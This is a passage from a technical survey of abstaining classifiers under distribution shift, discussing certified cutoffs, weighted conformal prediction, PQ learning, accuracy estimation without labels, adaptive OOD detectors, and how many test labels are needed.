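With a 5% error target and cutoffs certified on familiar data, the system answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. It also rejected every familiar input in five of the six runs, so distribution shift was not the main cause of the abstention. The main cause was too little calibration data. Even a cutoff with no observed errors needs at least 45 accepted calibration inputs before the upper bound on its error rate falls to 5%. The cutoffs here accepted between 60 and 350, so Saeed and colleagues could certify one only if its observed error rate was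 below about 2% to 3%. The search also started with the strictest cutoff, which accepts the fewest calibration inputs and so has the least data to support it. In one run, that cutoff failed and ended the search, although later candidates would have passed.

At a 10% target, the system answered a useful share of inputs. The table compares it with three other rules. "Pooled data" means the familiar tasks plus two other tasks that simulate a distribution shift. The conformal rule answers when the prediction set contains one label.

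| Rule at a 10% target | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: errors | 0.6B: tests above 10% | 4B: answered | 4B: errors | 4B: tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, certified on pooled data | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets with one label | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned score, full system | 33% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
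| Learned score, stricter of two cutoffs | 33% | 5.8% | 3 of 27 | 53% | 3.8% | 2 of 27 |

The conformal rule answered the most inputs but had error rates of 12% and 25%. Distribution shift only partly explains these errors, since coverage does not guarantee accuracy on single-label sets even for familiar data. The highest class probability did poorly with the smaller model, although its cutoff had the same kind of certificate as the learned score's cutoff. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a probability such as 0.8 means something different with two options than with 77, so one cutoff does not suit both.

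The learned score had a low average error but still failed in some cases. With the larger model, five of its six violations came from a single training run, so chance differences between runs seem to have mattered as well as the shift. The best rule took one cutoff from the familiar tasks and another from the two stand-in tasks, then applied the stricter one to every input. Saeed and colleagues noticed this rule's advantage only afterwards and say it needs confirmation.

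On some test sets no cutoff would have worked, because accuracy changed within cells. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 79% on familiar tasks to 19% on the bank requests. Even among its most confident 5% of answers, between 30% and 60% were wrong on the bank requests and the finance tweets.

Distance did not help find errors in these tests. A score based only on distances to familiar texts ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, about the same as guessing. Adding the distances to the learned score increased the total number of violations across the 5%, 10% and 20% targets from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. The models often got distant bank requests wrong, but some easy test sets were also distant, and some exam questions they got wrong were close to familiar texts. In Schmaltz's tests, by contrast, distance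 accounted for nearly all the rejected posts. The two results are compatible because rejecting a whole unfamiliar source is a different task from finding the errors within it.

In a further test that comes close to pure concept shift, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from familiar questions, so every possible answer was wrong. The question text stayed the same, and so did its distance from the familiar data, so the system never switched to the more cautious cutoff it uses for unfamiliar inputs. It still answered about 60% of these questions with either model. With the larger model, the abstention rate varied too much to rely on, at 72%, 14% and 38% in the three runs.

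### Prediction sets that stay small

Prediction sets could in principle signal a shift by growing, which would make a system that answers only when the set has one label abstain more often. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*. They trained a classifier made of readable rules on seven datasets of numerical records and built conformal sets with a 90% coverage target in two ways. One used the classifier's class probabilities, and the other used a "plausibility" for each class, which stays high for all classes when few rules apply to an input.

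They then added Gaussian noise to every feature of the test records. With noise of one standard deviation, the classifier's accuracy was only 50%.

| Noise in every feature | Score | Coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Class probability | About 90% | About 1.1 |
| None | Plausibility | About 90% | 1.35 |
| One standard deviation | Class probability | 55.0% | 1.09 |
| One standard deviation | Plausibility | 77.3% | 4.10 |

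The sets based on class probabilities hardly changed in size, while their coverage fell by 35 percentage points. If none of them were empty, at least 91% contained a single label, and at most 60% of those labels were right. A system that answered whenever the set had one label would still have answered almost every input. The plausibility sets grew to four labels on average but still missed the 90% coverage target by a wide margin. A set of four labels is of little use as an answer and is mainly useful as a reason to abstain.

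Noise of this size in every feature is a harsh and artificial test. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried a milder shift on ten datasets. They hid one feature from the classifier, trained on records in the lower half of that feature's range, and tested on records in the upper half. The advantage of plausibility nearly vanished. Coverage was 69.7% with plausibility and 66.7% with class probabilities, and the prediction sets were small, averaging 1.36 labels with plausibility and 1.03 with class probabilities.

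They present this test as covariate shift, but hiding the feature probably also changes the relation between the remaining features and the label. For example, suppose the task is to predict illness from blood pressure, and age is the hidden feature. The same reading may indicate a different risk of illness in a 70-year-old than in a 30-year-old. Without age as a feature, moving from young to old patients is partly a concept shift, which would explain why neither kind of set grew enough. Such shifts in hidden variables are common in practice and harder to notice than noise.

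### Shifts that occur naturally

Artificial shifts let researchers control severity, but developers care more about real ones, such as a new hospital or bad weather. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers on both, using CIFAR-10 photographs with five levels of corruption and a cancer detection task with test images from a different hospital. At each acceptance rate, it compared selective accuracy with what a perfect ranking of the same answers would achieve. The gap widened as the shift grew, so abstention became less effective at separating easy inputs from hard ones. This is worse than a misplaced cutoff, because moving the cutoff cannot correct a bad ranking.

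A change in difficulty can make a cutoff useless even where the model does well. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated cutoffs on hard questions and applied them to easy ones, with a 10% limit on errors. The system answered none of the easy questions, though with a cutoff calibrated on easy questions it could have answered all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. When a cutoff calibrated on easy questions was applied to hard ones, the system rejected them all. The paper attributes this to the models' error rate of over 10% on hard questions. That explains why no cutoff calibrated on hard questions would meet the limit, but a cutoff calibrated on easy questions does not depend on that error rate. The system presumably rejected the hard questions because their uncertainty scores were higher, a fortunate result that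 isn't guaranteed.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran one of the few direct tests of a certified cutoff under natural shifts. Each system they studied combined several networks to detect cars in laser scans of a street. Its scores measured how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differed, or the uncertainty in their predictions that a car was there. The cutoff was meant to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung certified it under one condition and applied it unchanged under another, moving between near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and two public datasets with separately trained detectors.

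If each frame is treated as an independent example, the data show that some cutoffs exceeded their limit after a shift to far objects, rain or the other dataset. In rain, the AUROC of the scores did not fall, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would not have noticed that the cutoff no longer met the target.

The cutoffs that did meet their limit after a move rejected most of the correct detections. This is possible because the target is defined so that a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. If the system accepts something in fewer than 5% of frames, it meets a 5% limit even when every accepted detection is wrong. Abstaining also isn't a safe default here, because each time the system rejects a correct detection, the vehicle's planning software doesn't receive that detection of a real car. Patel and Jung therefore report the share of correct detections accepted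 by each cutoff that meets its limit.

But successive frames from one drive are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither dataset had enough to show that any cutoff met its limit, and no cutoff could be shown to fail after it was moved. The apparent failures in rain and at long range are plausible but unproven. Showing with 95% confidence that a cutoff meets a 5% limit in rain would take at least 59 independent recordings in rain, even if the system never accepted a wrong detection. Thousands of extra frames from the same drives would not reduce that number.

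## Resetting the cutoff with unlabelled test inputs

A deployed system collects test inputs long before anyone labels them. These inputs show the current input distribution but not the correct labels.

Suppose the review site's new length limit has raised every score by one standard deviation, so the 5% cutoff now rejects 26% of reviews. Moving the cutoff to the 95th percentile of last month's scores would bring the rejection rate back to about 5%. But scores would also rise if social media posts had started to arrive, and the new cutoff could then let most of those posts through. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which has happened, so resetting the cutoff requires either an assumption about the shift or some test labels.

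### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the distribution of inputs changes while the labels that go with a given input stay the same. They weight each calibration example by the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of inputs in the calibration data and $q$ is their density in use. If ironic reviews rise from 10% to 50% of inputs, each ironic calibration review gets a weight of 5 and each plain one a weight of 0.56.

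Let $s(x,y)$ measure how poorly label $y$ fits input $x$, for example one minus the model's probability for $y$, and let $s_i$ be this score for calibration example $i$ with its true label. The prediction set for a new input $x$ contains every label $y$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s(x,y)} w(x_i)+w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)+w(x)}>\alpha .$$

With equal weights, the left side is the ordinary conformal p-value. The weighted set contains a test input's true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof requires independent examples, a ratio $w$ known up to a constant factor, and no test inputs from regions where $p$ is zero.

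The same weights can correct an estimate of selective accuracy. In the earlier example of plain and ironic reviews, the weighted accuracy on accepted calibration reviews is about 84.5%, which matches the true accuracy after the shift. This requires no test labels because the calibration data already include labelled ironic reviews.

A developer rarely knows the ratio $w(x)$ but can estimate it by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs. If this classifier gives $x$ a probability $g(x)$ of being a test input, then $g(x)/(1-g(x))$ estimates $w(x)$ up to a constant factor.

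Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, each with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage on the shifted data. Weighting raised the average to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. The test favored the method because there were only five variables and the shift had exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two classifiers they used to estimate the ratio. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

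Estimating the ratio is much harder with thousands of features. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the weighted method has correct coverage only if the shift is a covariate shift and the developer knows the ratio exactly or can estimate it closely. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting works for any shift if the ratio for inputs and labels together is known, but they consider it practical mainly for covariate shift and label shift, where the ratio depends only on the input or only on the label.

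A developer who knows what caused the shift can sometimes avoid the difficult estimate. If the lengths of reviews have changed but reviews of a given length are the same as before, the correct weight is the ratio of the new length distribution to the old one. Under label shift, the developer needs only the new class frequencies. Suppose the model labels 96% of each class correctly and now labels 77.6% of reviews negative. If a share $\pi$ is truly negative, then $0.96\pi+0.04(1-\pi)=0.776$, so $\pi$ is 80%.

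### How many calibration examples are left

After weighting, a few calibration examples may count for much more than the rest. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are the same. For 1,000 reviews of which 100 are ironic, with the weights above, it is 360. In their wing-noise experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage varied more from split to split after weighting, by almost exactly as much as it did for unweighted calibration with only $\hat n$ examples.

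The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. If calibration inputs follow a standard Gaussian and test inputs follow the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\delta$, then $w(x)=e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}$. Under the calibration distribution, the average of $w$ is 1 and the average of $w^2$ is $e^{\delta^2}$, so for large samples

$$\hat n\approx n\,e^{-\delta^2}.$$

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Effective size of 1,000 calibration inputs |
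|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 1.5 | 105 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.1 |

At two standard deviations, 1,000 inputs are worth about 18, fewer than the 19 that an ordinary conformal cutoff needs for a 5% target. The value of 0.1 in the bottom row means the approximation fails there, since $\hat n$ can't be below 1 in an actual sample. In practice, one or two extreme inputs would then determine the cutoff.

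With several independent features, $\delta^2$ is the sum of the squared shifts. If each of 100 features shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations, $\delta^2$ is 4, and 1,000 calibration inputs again have an effective sample size of about 18. Shifts too small to notice in any one feature can therefore together make most of the calibration data useless.

When the calibration and test distributions do not overlap, every calibration input has a weight of zero. For example, if a classifier separates reviews from posts perfectly, the labelled reviews get no weight and provide no information about the model's accuracy on posts. The weighted prediction set is still safe to use, because the new input has all the weight and the set therefore contains every label. A system that answers only when the set has a single label then abstains. Weighted p-values for an unfamiliarity score fail in this case by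 preventing rejection. The p-value is at least the new input's share of the weight, so a system with a 5% target cannot reject an input whose share exceeds 5%.

### PQ learning

Weighting corrects estimates in regions where calibration data exist. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use unlabelled test inputs to decide where to abstain, and their guarantee holds even without any overlap. They call the task PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. The learner gets $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a region $S$ in which to answer. The goal is to keep the sum of two rates small:

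$$P(X\notin S)+Q\big(X\in S,\ h(X)\ne f(X)\big)\le\epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the true labelling. The first term is the false-alarm rate. The second is the share of all test inputs that the system answers wrongly.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples and start by accepting everything.
2. Search for another classifier $c$ of the same type that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
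3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose a message is spam when its number of links lies between two unknown limits. In the training data, all spam has 10 to 20 links, and all other messages have fewer than 5 or more than 29. Suppose $h$ labels messages with 10 to 20 links as spam. A rule that labels messages with 5 to 29 links as spam fits the training data equally well. The two rules disagree on messages with 5 to 9 or 21 to 29 links, and Rejectron rejects these if enough test messages fall in those ranges.

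The test inputs matter even more if the training data contain no spam. The spam range could then lie in any gap between training messages, however narrow, so a cautious learner without test inputs would have to reject nearly everything it had not already seen. Rejectron rejects only the gaps where many test messages fall. It also protects against the bot that posts copies of one review. If $h$ mislabels that review, some other classifier of the same type will disagree with $h$ on it, and Rejectron will reject the copies because they make up a large share of the test inputs.

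The argument for few errors is short. The true labelling $f$ also agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so it is one of the candidates for $c$. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs it still accepts, $f$ would disagree with it that often and the algorithm would not stop. False alarms stay rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example, and new inputs from $P$ resemble the training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error term is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and the false-alarm rate is at most $\epsilon^*$. The value of this limit is

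$$\epsilon^*=\frac{\sqrt{8nd\ln(2n)}+8\ln(16/\delta)}{n} .$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appears in the impossibility theorems for learning without test inputs. Those theorems don't apply to PQ learning, partly because it uses test inputs and partly because it counts wrong answers instead of misses.

For $d=10$, the bound requires about two million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to limit the error term to 5%. Modern neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, which makes the bound useless for them. A sharper proof would not help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show that for some problems every learner needs a number of examples proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$. Without a shift, the number needed is proportional to $d/\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors.

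The guarantee's error term also counts wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, not just accepted ones. If it is 5% and the system accepts only a tenth of the inputs, half of its answers may be wrong. The bound on rejections applies to $P$, so the system may reject nearly all inputs from $Q$. The guarantee implies only that the rejection rate on $Q$ exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is close to 1 for reviews and posts.

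The assumption most likely to fail is that the true labelling belongs to the set of classifiers being considered and is the same for $P$ and $Q$. This excludes concept shift and noisy labels, although Goldwasser and colleagues analyze noisy labels separately. If even the best classifier has an error rate of $\eta$ on both distributions, no method can guarantee that the rates of errors and false alarms are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 7% when $\eta$ is 4%.

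Rejectron stops after at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds, because each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. At $\epsilon=0.05$, that is at most 20 extra training runs. Each run trains a classifier to match the labels of $h$ on the training examples, which get very high weights, and to give the opposite labels on the accepted test inputs. The proof assumes that each run finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which ordinary neural network training does not guarantee.

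Goldwasser and colleagues tested a cruder version on handwritten letters. They trained one classifier on eight lowercase letters and a second to distinguish training images from test images. The system rejected any image that the second classifier confidently identified as a test image. In one test set, half the images were uppercase letters. In another, half were nearly identical copies of a few letters that the first classifier had got wrong. With a suitable cutoff, the system had few errors and few false alarms on both sets. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the uppercase set and 77% on the other.

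The second classifier is the same kind that provides weights for conformal prediction, so a developer could use one classifier both to weight calibration inputs and to reject test inputs. Inputs with a very large $w(x)$ are much more common in use than in calibration, so they are the ones to reject. Rejecting them also prevents a few examples from dominating the calibration. In the Gaussian example with a shift of two standard deviations, a system that abstains when $w(x)$ exceeds 10 rejects 44% of test inputs but only 1.6% of inputs like the calibration data. Within the accepted region, the effective size of 1,000 calibration inputs rises from 18 to 178.

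*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a shift is likely to harm a given model. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) apply PQ learning to sequences of actions, such as driving. Their learner receives an expert's actions in one environment but only the resulting situations in another, such as dashcam videos without steering data. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any policy in a small comparison group would act differently.

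If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the sequence length. Goel and colleagues remove most of this dependence by checking whole sequences. Their results are theoretical, and they too require unlabelled data from the new environment, here recordings of the same expert working there.

### Estimating accuracy without test labels

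A developer may first want to know whether the model has become less accurate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy using a cutoff on the model's confidence. The developer chooses the cutoff so that the share of calibration inputs below it equals the model's error rate on the calibration data. The share of unlabelled test inputs below the same cutoff is then the estimated error rate on the test inputs.

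For example, a model that mislabels 4% of calibration reviews gets a cutoff at the 4th percentile of confidence. If 15% of new texts fall below this cutoff, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The inputs below the cutoff don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the share below the cutoff rises and falls with the error rate. In tests on images and text with several kinds of shift, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

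ATC is not designed to estimate selective accuracy. If the system accepts only inputs above the ATC cutoff, ATC's accuracy estimate for those inputs is always 100%. A developer could instead use only the accepted calibration inputs to choose a second, higher cutoff, so that the share of those inputs below it matches the error rate on those inputs. This adaptation relies on the same assumption about confidence and would need separate testing.

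Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a developer can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. This is true even if they know that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift.

Suppose half of all calibration reviews are negative, and the word "boring" occurs in 90% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. A model that labels a review negative exactly when it contains the word has an error rate of 20%. The share of reviews with the word then rises from 60% to 78%. Under label shift, 80% of reviews are now negative, and the model's error rate has fallen to 14%. Under covariate shift, a review with the word is still negative 75% of the time, and the error rate has risen to 22%. The unlabelled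 reviews are the same in both cases, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both.

ATC fails when errors increase without a matching drop in confidence. When a slang word reverses its meaning, the texts and the model's confidence stay the same, so ATC still estimates 95% accuracy when the true figure is 86%. It also overestimates accuracy on pictures from a new class, such as dogs, if the model confidently classifies them as cats. A drop in ATC's estimate is therefore a useful warning, but a steady estimate is not good evidence that the model is still accurate.

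### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors update themselves continuously from unlabelled test inputs. One type keeps a dictionary of inputs it has classified as OOD and gives higher scores to new inputs that resemble them. It adds the highest-scoring inputs from each batch, always taking the same share of the batch. If a batch contains only in-distribution inputs, the detector still adds some of them to the dictionary. Similar in-distribution inputs then get higher scores, which makes further mistakes more likely.

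Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, models this feedback. Let $\rho$ be the share of familiar inputs in the dictionary. In the model, the expected share of familiar inputs among the next additions is

$$q(\rho)=a+b\rho .$$

The constant $a$ is the rate of mistakes with a clean dictionary, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. If $b$ is below 1, $\rho$ settles at $a/(1-b)$, or at 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. If $b$ is 1 or more, the dictionary eventually fills with familiar inputs, even if $a$ is tiny. With $a=0.05$, familiar inputs end up making up 10% of the dictionary for $b=0.5$ and 91% for $b=0.945$.

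Balachandran measured $a$ and $b$ in 96 combinations of models and datasets, covering images, text and documents. The average $a$ was about 0.05, and $b$ was between 0.93 and 0.96. The detectors were therefore below the threshold at $b=1$, but close enough to it that small mistakes accumulated until more than 90% of the dictionaries' contents were familiar. In streams where OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, updating the detector lowered its average AUROC by 0.163. When the experiment was repeated with new random seeds, the drop was 0.114. The problem was worst when OOD inputs were rarest, because most batches then contained none.

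The evidence is strong for the feedback but weaker for a precise threshold. Balachandran defines the critical share of OOD inputs as the lowest one at which the dictionary becomes at least half familiar, and reports that predictions matched observations in all 96 settings. But the experiments covered only four shares, from 1% to 50%, and the critical share was about 1%, the lowest tested. Balachandran also attributes the similar values of $b$ to the rule of adding a fixed share of each batch, so other update rules may behave differently.

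The proposed fix compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs, never with the dictionary. An input enters the dictionary only if its conformal p-value is below about 0.006. Some familiar inputs still enter by mistake, but they no longer make further mistakes more likely. In the main experiments, familiar inputs never made up more than 11.1% of the dictionary. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the OOD inputs, as long as the familiar ones remain exchangeable with the reserve.

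However, at the same limit on false alarms, the system with the repaired dictionary detected fewer OOD inputs than one that used the original score alone, by a median of 11 percentage points. For the detectors in this study, not updating the dictionary would have worked better.

### Recalibrating on a mixed stream

A cutoff can become outdated even if the detector stays the same. In Balachandran's tests, cutoffs set from training data to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 19.4% on average, because the scores of familiar inputs had drifted. Balachandran's second method, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), sets a new cutoff from recent test inputs without knowing which of them are familiar.

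The idea is to limit rejections in the whole stream. Suppose at most a share $\pi_{\max}$ of the stream is OOD, and the system rejects a share $\alpha(1-\pi_{\max})$ of all inputs. Even if every rejected input is familiar, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi_{\max})}{1-\pi}\le\alpha,$$

where $\pi\le\pi_{\max}$ is the true OOD share. With a target of 10% and at most 10% OOD inputs, the system can reject 9% of the stream. CDC also subtracts a margin for sampling error, which is about two percentage points for 4,000 recent inputs.

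The developer can choose $\pi_{\max}$ as a matter of policy or estimate it from the conformal p-values of recent inputs. Half of the familiar inputs should have p-values above 0.5, while most OOD inputs should have p-values below it. If 45% of all p-values are above 0.5, the familiar share is about 90% and the OOD share about 10%. If the scores of familiar inputs drift upward, their p-values fall, which raises the estimated OOD share and makes the new cutoff more cautious. The estimate is too low only if enough OOD inputs have p-values above 0.5 to outweigh this effect, and the developer cannot check this without labels.

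Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs with substantial drift and at most 10% OOD inputs. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a target of 10%. But in the median run, CDC caught only 67% as many OOD inputs as a cutoff calibrated on current inputs known to be familiar. Balachandran is the only author and did not release the code with the paper.

Some loss of detection is unavoidable. Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts are OOD, and their scores are distributed exactly like the highest tenth of familiar scores. Above the old 10% cutoff there are then 500 OOD texts and 950 familiar ones. The same 1,450 high scores could also come from familiar texts whose scores have drifted, with no OOD texts at all. To keep false alarms at 10% in that case, the system may reject only 1,000 of the 10,000 texts. Since nothing in the scores separates the two groups, it catches at most $1000/1450$,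 or 69%, of the OOD texts. In general, the limit is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)} .$$

This limit applies to the worst case, in which OOD inputs look exactly like the most unusual familiar ones. Balachandran acknowledges that the benchmark OOD inputs were easier than this, so CDC's similar figure of 67% does not show that CDC is close to the best possible method.

### What a few test labels buy

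*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlabelled inputs can't always determine how loose a separate threshold for each class needs to be. Suppose the new texts include a group of sarcastic posts to which the model gives a low probability of being negative. The threshold for "negative" must be loose enough to include these posts if many of them are truly negative, but not if none are. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a method that is safe in both must return unnecessarily large prediction sets when none of the posts are negative.

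Their solution is to label some test inputs from every class and set each threshold with a binomial bound. To get a usable threshold for all $K$ classes at once, with confidence $1-\delta$ and a coverage target of $1-\alpha$, the number of labels per class must be at least

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

At 95% coverage and 95% confidence, each class needs 86 labels when there are two classes, 117 when there are ten and 207 when there are 1,000. If a class has fewer, its threshold becomes infinite and the class appears in every prediction set.

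These minimums make the thresholds usable but not precise. Setting thresholds within $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values takes a total number of labels proportional to $K\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires about four times as many. Han and colleagues prove that no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate in the worst case. Rare classes require even more labels if the labelled inputs are a random sample of the stream. For a class that makes up 1% of inputs, finding 86 examples takes about 8,600 labels on average.

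Checking the overall accuracy of an existing cutoff takes much less labelling, because the developer needs to label only accepted inputs. If 59 randomly chosen accepted inputs contain no errors, selective accuracy is at least 95% with 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift has occurred. Schmaltz's estimator accepted about 1% of posts with Phi-3.5, so finding 59 accepted posts would take around 6,000 unlabelled posts but only 59 labels. Testing accuracy within each predicted class would be nearly as easy. Accuracy within each true class is harder to test, because the developer cannot tell before labelling which accepted inputs belong to a rare class.

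Test labels can also improve the score itself. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, leave the old classifier unchanged and split the labelled test data in two. They train an audit model on one part to predict whether the old classifier is right. The audit model can use the input, its distance from the training data and the classifier's probabilities. They use the other part to calibrate prediction sets that use the audit model's output. The sets have the target average coverage however poor the audit model is, because the calibration examples come from the test distribution.

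Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 2,000 labels on tumour images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. Every method reached the 90% target for average coverage. But ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target on images where the old classifier was unreliable, even though its calibration data came from the new mix. The audited sets had higher coverage on those images and were about the same size on average. Retraining the classifier on the same few labels gave larger sets that did not distinguish well between easy and hard images.

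One version of the method guarantees coverage separately for inputs that the audit model rates reliable and those it rates unreliable. The guarantee weakens if the audit model sorts inputs wrongly. If 10% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 1% of all inputs in the wrong group, coverage among the truly unreliable inputs can be up to 11 percentage points below the 90% target.

The audit model's output is a natural score for an abstaining classifier, since it estimates the probability that the answer is right under the new distribution. The developer would still have to set the cutoff with a bound on accuracy, because coverage does not guarantee accuracy among single-label answers. Splitting 200 test labels evenly leaves 100 labelled inputs for setting the cutoff. For a 95% accuracy target at 95% confidence, a cutoff fixed in advance would have to accept at least 59 of those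 inputs with no errors, or at least 93 with one error.
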